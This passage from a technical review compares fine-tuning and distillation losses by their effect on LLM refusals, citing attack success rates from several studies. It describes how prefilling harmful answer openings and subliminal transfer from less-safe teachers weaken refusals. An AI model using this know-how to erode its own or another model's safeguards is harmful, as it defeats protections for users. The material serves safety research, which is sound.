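A small experiment provides more direct evidence that the direction affects refusals. To encourage refusal, the team used the original model's refusal direction to adjust the internal activity of students trained without the template. On 40 harmful prompts, the ASR fell from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to 0% for Gemma and from 12.5% to 0% for Qwen. They didn't test whether the adjusted models also refused harmless requests. They also didn't repeat the measurements for reverse KL, which could have shown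 whether Gemma's lower ASR with that loss came with a smaller change in direction.

### Distilling refusals from o1-mini's answers

Imitating a safe teacher's text can weaken a model's refusals, even when the text is meant to teach refusal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected o1-mini's answers to 28,190 harmful requests in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them with cross-entropy. They then tested the models on 3,150 requests from another multilingual dataset, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Although the training data was safety data rather than harmless task data, the study shows a risk of training a student to copy a teacher's answers.

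| Student | ASR before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

The teacher's ASR was 3.1%, and none of the students trained on all the answers was nearly as safe. Gemma's ASR rose by 16.6 points. Across repeated runs with different seeds, it averaged 19.73%, with a standard deviation of 1.10 points. Updating all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA produced a similar ASR of 19.8%. Llama's ASR rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

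The team suspects that the harm comes from what it calls boundary answers. These are safe replies that discuss a sensitive subject in detail, such as a careful account of a controversial historical event. Another language model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Training on only the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than before training and reduced the harm to Gemma by more than half.

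That selection also removed over 40% of the training data. The team didn't run a control on a random sample of the same size, so some of the improvement could come from shorter training. They also didn't report over-refusal, and a model trained only on simple refusals might refuse too much. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by four to nine points with either dataset. Still, both Gemma students were trained with cross-entropy, so the gap of almost ten points between them comes from the selection and amount of text.

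Zhang, Liu and colleagues also cite an anonymous manuscript that reports that distilling on a teacher's logits does more damage than distilling on its written answers. Their summary doesn't show whether the two methods used the same text or reached the same utility, so we can't tell from it whether soft targets are less safe. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, replacing half of the SFT loss with forward KL had no consistent effect across the three families.

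### Unsafe traits in harmless text

A teacher model that no longer refuses some harmful requests can pass on that weakness to a student trained on its answers to harmless prompts. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named the general effect, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it, subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the weakness the student acquires.

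They used versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that refused less often than the originals, to varying degrees. Each version answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the team removed repetitive or failed answers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, called a student, on each set of answers. Control students trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. All the students learned from text alone, without soft targets, and used the same training settings. The table shows ASRs on 100 harmful requests.

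| Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (original) | 2% | 4% (original) | 6% |
| 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The team expresses the transfer as a ratio:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{altered teacher}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}.$$

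For the least safe Llama-2 teacher, $\tau=(33-2)/(97-1)\approx0.32$, so the student acquired about a third of the teacher's extra compliance. For Qwen2.5, the ratio reached $(60-6)/(92-4)\approx0.61$. Llama-2 students changed little until their teacher complied with nearly all harmful requests, whereas Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teachers did.

The largest effects are too large for the small test set to explain. The 95% confidence interval for the least safe Qwen2.5 student runs from 49.7% to 69.4%, compared with 2.8% to 12.5% for its control. It is less clear what the students learned from. The prompts were harmless, but the altered teachers may have answered in a more eager or obedient tone, and Eiras and colleagues found that an obedient style in harmless data can weaken refusals. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, so the results may not apply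 to a student from another family. Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues suggests the effect can fail when the two start from different base models.

Konig and colleagues didn't compare losses. Soft targets could pass on more of an unsafe trait than text does, because they also reveal small changes in the probabilities of words the teacher didn't choose. In Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the teacher may have lost many refusals during its own training on Dolly, and the student could have inherited some of that damage through forward KL. But inheritance isn't needed to explain the student's 51% ASR, because SFT on Dolly's answers, with no teacher, gave 53%.

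## Losses designed to keep safety

Unlike the losses compared so far, some losses were designed specifically to protect refusals, and experiments by the several teams behind them show that changing the loss can change safety. On a small set of harmful training examples, plain SFT raised Llama-2's ASR to 88.9%, while one of these losses kept it at 4.6%. The effect is far smaller on harmless data, and a gentler start to training explains most of the best-known result.

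### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) follows up on the 2023 experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, using the same 330 harmful requests and the same kind of GPT-4 judge. The paper argues that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests.

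To test how much those openings matter, the team forced base models, which have had no safety training, to start their answers with a refusal phrase. Llama-2's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0% with the same two phrases. A base model already continues a refusal sensibly once it has begun one, so safety training needs to teach little more than the opening.

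Forcing the chat model to begin with the opening of a harmful answer had the opposite effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR was 42.1% when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply and 57.0% when they supplied forty. They also found that the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models to refuse. People writing example refusals naturally refuse from the first word, rather than starting to give bomb instructions and then stopping. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful beginnings, so training rarely penalizes them or teaches the model to recover from them.

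Harmless fine-tuning can disturb the same positions. Chat models have fixed openings for ordinary requests too, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task datasets often start directly with the answer. The model gives those direct starts a low probability, so cross-entropy has its largest gradients on the first tokens. The team hypothesises that these large early gradients lead to the lost refusals. When it fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two task datasets, most of the rise in ASR came in the first ten updates. On Samsum, a dialogue summarisation dataset, ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in those ten updates and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On SQL Create Context, which involves turning questions into database queries, ASR was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

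### Deriving the token-wise constrained loss

If a few tokens carry most of the safety behaviour, a developer could limit how far fine-tuning moves those tokens and leave the rest free. The team's loss does this with a piece of DPO. Since an ordinary task dataset has no rejected answers, the loss keeps only the half of DPO's formula for the preferred answer and applies it to each token separately:

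$$-\log\sigma(\beta_t\log r_t),\qquad r_t=\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio $r_t$ shows how far the model has moved from the frozen copy on the token at position $t$. The gradient of this expression is

$$-\beta_t\,\sigma(-\beta_t\log r_t)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

At the start of training $r_t=1$ and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so the gradient is $\beta_t/2$ times that of cross-entropy. Multiplying by $2/\beta_t$ removes that factor, and adding up the positions gives the full loss:

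$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\log r_t).$$

Because $\sigma(-\beta\log r)=1/(1+r^{\beta})$, its gradient at each position is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model at position $t$.

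| Token's probability compared with the frozen copy | $\beta_t=0.1$ | $\beta_t=0.5$ | $\beta_t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.6 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 50 times | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

With a small $\beta_t$, the loss is nearly the same as cross-entropy. With a large one, the push to raise a token's probability fades once that probability exceeds the frozen copy's, and grows to at most double strength if it falls below. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The looser limit on the first token than on the next four may help the model learn a new format. If the chat model gives the opening word of a database query a probability of 0.01, training must raise it fiftyfold to reach 0.5, and at $\beta_t=2$ the push would be almost gone long before then.

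The loss requires no harmful requests or safety data. It limits how much fine-tuning changes the openings of harmless answers, which can protect refusals only because the model uses the same parameters to produce both.

### Results on harmless tasks

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for three epochs on each task. For the constrained loss, they added a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. At the first update, this loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy for any $\beta_t$, so without a warm-up the model could lose refusals before the limits take effect. In the table, utility is accuracy for GSM8K and single-word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

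| Task | Training | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | None | 1.5% | 25.5 |
| | SFT | 23.4% | 51.7 |
| | SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 51.9 |
| | Constrained | 23.1% | 50.2 |
| | Constrained with warm-up | 3.2% | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context | None | 1.5% | 14.9 |
| | SFT | 15.4% | 99.1 |
| | SFT with warm-up | 3.3% | 99.1 |
| | Constrained | 2.0% | 98.6 |
| | Constrained with warm-up | 3.2% | 98.5 |
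| GSM8K | None | 1.5% | 25.5 |
| | SFT | 3.3% | 41.7 |
| | SFT with warm-up | 2.9% | 41.6 |
| | Constrained | 3.1% | 37.2 |
| | Constrained with warm-up | 2.0% | 37.4 |

The paper's main results compare SFT without a warm-up to the constrained loss with one, which overstates the new loss's effect on Samsum. ASR there falls from 23.4% to 3.2%, but adding the warm-up to plain SFT lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between 3.8% and 3.2% is only about two requests out of 330. Without a warm-up, the constrained loss was no safer on Samsum than plain SFT. On SQL Create Context, the warm-up and the constrained loss each lowered ASR on their own.

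Plain SFT did little damage to safety on GSM8K, the task closest to the tutoring company's. With a warm-up for both, the constrained loss led to about three fewer harmful replies in 330 than plain SFT and lowered accuracy by four points. On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which the team trained at a lower learning rate, plain SFT left ASR between 2.0% and 2.9% on all three tasks, so the constrained loss could improve safety very little.

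Varying the strength of the limit supports the same conclusion. With $\beta_t=0.1$ at every position, the loss is close to cross-entropy, and ASR was 3.9%, 3.3% and 4.0% on the three tasks, similar to SFT with a warm-up. With $\beta_t=2$ at every position, ASR was slightly lower, at 2.0% to 2.6%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety gain comes from the loss, not the warm-up. Their runs on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers support this. When both methods included a warm-up, the attack success rate was 89.4% for SFT and 4.6% for the constrained loss. Every target answer in those runs teaches the model to comply with a harmful request, which no answer in harmless data does, and the constrained loss stops the model from learning the compliant opening.

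The same paper also describes an alternative that keeps cross-entropy. Before any task training, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. When they later fine-tuned that model with plain SFT and no warm-up, ASR was 2.1% on Samsum, 3.8% on SQL Create Context and 0.9% on GSM8K, with normal utility. The extra safety training therefore protected the model about as well as the new loss did.

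### A KL penalty that depends on risk

A plain KL penalty treats every training example alike. According to *Learning to Stay Safe*, this forces a bad choice, because a weak penalty fails when harmful examples slip into the data and a strong one prevents the model from learning its task. The paper's method adjusts the penalty with a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \beta=0.1+0.8\,s.$$

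At zero risk, the loss is nine parts cross-entropy to one part KL. At maximum risk, the proportions are reversed.

The score comes from one of two sources. One is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer and estimates whether the request is harmful. The other is a separate language model with 20 billion parameters that rates written answers from 1 to 5. The two sources gave similar results on harmful data.

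When harmful examples made up 1% of an Alpaca training set, five chat models had ASRs of 70–93% after plain SFT and 3–5% after training with the adaptive method. The adaptive models' win rates in a test of answer quality were one to four percentage points lower. The method greatly improved safety and modestly reduced answer quality, but the training data again contained harmful answers.

For harmless data, the paper reports results on GSM8K.

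| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, adaptive | ASR, SFT | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The adaptive method beat SFT on both accuracy and safety for every model. But fine-tuning on mathematics made four of the five models worse at it, and a company would do better not to fine-tune those four. The general training settings were 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which may be too much for models that already solve most of the problems. When training harms both accuracy and safety, anything that reduces the total change to the model will improve both. Only Qwen2.5-3B gained from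 fine-tuning, and its ASRs under the two methods differ by two requests out of 300.

The extra data is another possible cause. According to an appendix, the team repeatedly sampled from a set of 300 harmful requests with refusals during fine-tuning to reinforce safe behaviour. The paper's loss formula has no term for these examples, and the description of plain SFT doesn't mention them. If only the adaptive runs used them, the two methods differed in data as well as loss.

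### Adaptive and fixed penalties compared

The paper tests a fixed KL penalty only on entirely harmful data. The best fixed setting, with a weight of 0.1 on cross-entropy and 0.9 on KL, gave an ASR of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. The adaptive method gave similar results, 9.06% and 6.67%. This is expected, because a working risk score should stay near 1 on such data, which turns the adaptive loss into that same fixed loss. The experiment therefore can't show a benefit from adapting.

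Harmless data creates the same problem at low risk scores. If the risk score stays near 0 on mathematics problems, the adaptive method amounts to a fixed penalty with about a ninth of the weight of cross-entropy. That is still over 100 times the weight used in *Objective Matters*, where the KL penalty was too weak for a real test. The GSM8K results may therefore show the effect of an ordinary KL penalty of reasonable strength. Running that fixed penalty alongside the adaptive one would be an easy way to find out.

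Adapting the penalty should help most on mixed data, since a fixed penalty can't be both strong on the harmful 1% and weak on the rest. On such data, the paper compares its adaptive method with SFT and the token-wise constrained loss, but not with a fixed KL penalty. Across five models trained with 1% harmful data, the constrained loss gave ASRs of about 7%, slightly above the adaptive method's 3–5%. The paper mainly used LoRA for its own method and full fine-tuning for the constrained loss, although a separate test on harmful data found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

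### Gradient surgery and the case for soft safety targets

Both methods so far apply their penalty to the task prompts. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, add a second objective on harmful prompts and deal with the case where the two objectives pull in different directions. At each update, they compute the gradient of the task loss, $g_{\text{task}}$, and the gradient of a safety loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that improves the task makes the safety loss worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

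$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The final update uses $g'_{\text{task}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ is a weight, normally 1. If $g_{\text{task}}=(3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(0,1)$, adding them without surgery gives $(3,0)$, which has no component in the safety direction. The surgery first changes the task gradient to $g'_{\text{task}}=(3,0)$, so the sum is $(3,1)$ and the update still improves safety.

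On harmless data, the method has little conflict to remove. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. For the tutoring company, the method would therefore mostly reduce to the task loss plus a safety term. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that low gradient conflict did not guarantee safety, so low conflict wouldn't prove that mathematics training is safe.

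A developer could train a model to stay safe by using cross-entropy on written refusals to harmful prompts. Yi and colleagues instead minimise the forward KL divergence from the original chat model to the model in training, on the same prompts. They argue that written refusals provide less information per prompt because they reward only one token at each position, whereas the chat model's full distribution also shows which other tokens would be safe and which wouldn't.

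The team fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on data that was 10% harmful. With only 10 safety prompts, 31.5% of replies were harmful when the model was trained on written refusals, and 4.6% when it was trained on KL targets. The team reports that cross-entropy training on refusals needed at least 100 examples to be comparably safe. In another comparison, apparently with 20% harmful data, written refusals still did worse, with 11.7% of replies harmful against 4.4% for KL targets.

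Lower noise would explain much of the advantage of soft targets, since ten written answers are a poor sample of what a teacher model might produce. If so, the advantage should be large when data is scarce and shrink as more data is added.

However, the two targets also differ in source, since the written answers came from an external safety collection and the soft targets came from the chat model itself. At the start of training, the model matches its own frozen copy exactly, so the KL term has no gradient. It affects training only once the model's refusals begin to change. Cross-entropy on refusals from the external collection changes the model from the first update. A cleaner comparison would use refusals that the chat model wrote, once as text and once as soft targets.

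Safety data alone worked about as well as gradient surgery when little of the training data was harmful. With 5% harmful data, mixing 100 safety examples into SFT gave a harmful rate of 3.1%, compared with 3.3% for gradient surgery. With 25% harmful data, the rates were 37.5% and 4.2%. The paper does not report harmful rates after training on entirely harmless data, but the trend suggests that gradient surgery would add little beyond the safety examples in that case.

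### Forward or reverse KL when the data includes harmful requests

Methods that use KL to protect refusals differ in which direction they use. *SafeGrad* uses forward KL, *Learning to Stay Safe* uses reverse KL, and OPSA, the on-policy safety method from an earlier section, uses an equal mixture of the two.

When a KL penalty is used to keep a model near its own frozen copy, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters while the two models stay close. If the frozen copy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the trained model gives them 0.65, 0.08 and 0.27, forward KL is 0.0059 and reverse KL is 0.0057. The difference is much larger when a firm refusal weakens. If the frozen copy refuses a request with probability 0.999 and the trained model with probability 0.5, forward KL is 0.69 and reverse KL is 2.76, because reverse KL heavily penalizes giving probability to a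 reply that the frozen copy almost rules out. On harmful prompts, reverse KL would therefore guard more strictly against the early loss of refusals.

Distillation is different, because the teacher starts out safer than the student. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies chat models that refuse harmful requests well in English but badly in some other languages. The teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The student's prompt is a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher's prompt adds the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher on text generated by either of them, and needs no pre-written answers.

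The method also gives some tokens more weight, for much the same reason as the token-wise constrained loss. Each token's weight is the teacher's confidence score multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's top choice. If the confidence score is 0.8, the weight before rescaling is 0.72 when the student gives that choice a probability of 0.1, and 0.04 when the student gives it 0.95.

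Reverse KL reportedly did best in the team's comparison of divergences. Qwen3-8B's average ASR on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, fell from 21.68% before training to 10.04% with reverse KL and 12.79% with forward KL. In OPSA, by contrast, forward KL cut harm most but also led to the most over-refusal.

The choice of metric can't explain the whole conflict, since the two studies' findings on harm also differ. But it does matter to a developer, who would choose forward KL in OPSA if they compared losses only by attack success rate (ASR), and would miss that it makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

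The source of the training text is also a weak explanation, because OPSA trains on the student's own text, and Qin and colleagues train on both the student's and the teacher's. The training prompts differ more. OPSA includes harmless prompts, for which the teacher is instructed to be helpful, whereas the multilingual training set consists of harmful requests, so nothing in it directly discourages over-refusal.

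The teacher's instruction and the student's starting point could matter more than any of these, because they decide which loss pushes harder. Reduce the first token to a choice between refusing and complying, and let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and the teacher's probability of refusing. The gradients on the refusal logit from the theory section become

$$\text{forward KL: } p-q,\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

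With a teacher that refuses 99% of the time, the values are as follows. A larger negative number means a stronger push towards refusal.

| Student's probability of refusing | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.94 | −0.36 |
| 0.2 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −1.15 |
| 0.8 | −0.19 | −0.51 |

Reverse KL pushes harder on a student that still refuses fairly often, and forward KL pushes harder on one that has almost stopped. Before training, Qwen3-8B complied with 10–22% of MultiJail requests in seven of the eight languages other than English and Chinese, and with 95% in Swahili. Reverse KL would therefore have the advantage in the seven languages, and forward KL should have it in Swahili. Comparing the two directions in each language would test this explanation. It could also explain OPSA's result if the small model in that comparison rarely refused at first. However, the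 share of requests a model refuses is only a rough guide to its probability of refusing each one.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for OPSA's ranking. An equal mixture of two losses should normally give results between those of each loss alone. In OPSA, the mixture's results fell outside that range on all five tests of harm and over-refusal, and the team used only one random seed. The gap reported in the multilingual study is also under three points, and the choice of seed can produce differences that small.

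The ranking of ordinary losses can also change between test sets when a model is trained on safety data. For comparison, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on written safety answers with three such losses. On MultiJail, the model's average attack success rate (ASR) was 17.1% with SFT, 19.1% with ORPO and 19.5% with DPO. On a second set of requests, PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 19.0% with SFT and 18.9% with both ORPO and DPO.

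### What the methods need and what they cost

The token-wise constrained loss and a fixed KL penalty need only the task data and a frozen copy of the model. The other methods also use information about harmful requests, so they are harder to compare with SFT on task data alone. Multilingual self-distillation needs translated harmful requests but not answers to them, *SafeGrad* needs about 100 requests with safe answers, and adaptive regularisation needs a trained risk classifier or a judge.

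| Method | Needed besides task data | Utility compared with SFT | Computation compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise constrained loss | Frozen copy | 0.6 to 4.3 points lower on Llama-2 | Same time, twice the memory |
| Adaptive, with classifier | Frozen copy, labelled requests, classifier | 2.7 to 4.5 points higher on GSM8K, but usually below the untrained model | Same time, twice the memory |
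| Adaptive, with judge | Frozen copy, 20-billion-parameter judge | Not listed separately for GSM8K | 1.18 times the time, twice the memory |
| *SafeGrad* with written refusals | Safety examples | 0.7 points lower on sentiment analysis | Twice the memory-hours |
| *SafeGrad* with KL targets | Frozen copy, safety examples | 0.9 points lower on sentiment analysis | 3.8 times the memory-hours |

The computation figures for the constrained loss come from *Learning to Stay Safe*. Memory-hours are the memory in use multiplied by the length of training, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows.

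*SafeGrad* needs fewer safety prompts than it uses by default. With KL targets, 20 prompts gave a harmful rate of 3.5%, slightly lower than with 100. Raising the weight $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful rate by only one percentage point, from 4.4% to 3.4%, and lowered the task score by about one point.

None of the three papers behind this table reports a test of over-refusal. This is a serious gap for methods that train on refusals, because OPSA sharply raised over-refusal on one model. The constrained loss and the plain KL penalty seem less likely to raise it, because they keep the model near its original behaviour and don't train it to refuse. OPSA-style training is also slow, because the student model must keep generating new text.

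### Ordinary losses lack the protective term

Every loss in this section includes a term meant to preserve either the original model's probabilities or its answers to harmful requests. Cross-entropy on worked solutions, dynamic fine-tuning and distillation from a larger teacher have no such term. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, which may refuse less often than the student did before training.

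The constrained loss gives a rough idea of how much the form of the loss alone protects safety, since $\beta_t$ moves it gradually away from cross-entropy. Although this loss is designed to protect refusals, going from plain SFT to its recommended setting changed ASR by less than one point on each task when the data was harmless and training included a warm-up. A similar gap between two losses designed for accuracy would be hard to detect with 330 requests.

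That comparison covers one model at one learning rate, and ordinary losses can differ in ways this family doesn't include. For example, forward and reverse KL change which wrong tokens lose probability, while the constrained loss changes only how strongly each token is pushed. A direct test would train the same chat model on the same mathematics problems with cross-entropy, forward KL and reverse KL, using a warm-up and a tuned learning rate for each. It would also include the constrained loss as a benchmark for how much protection is possible.
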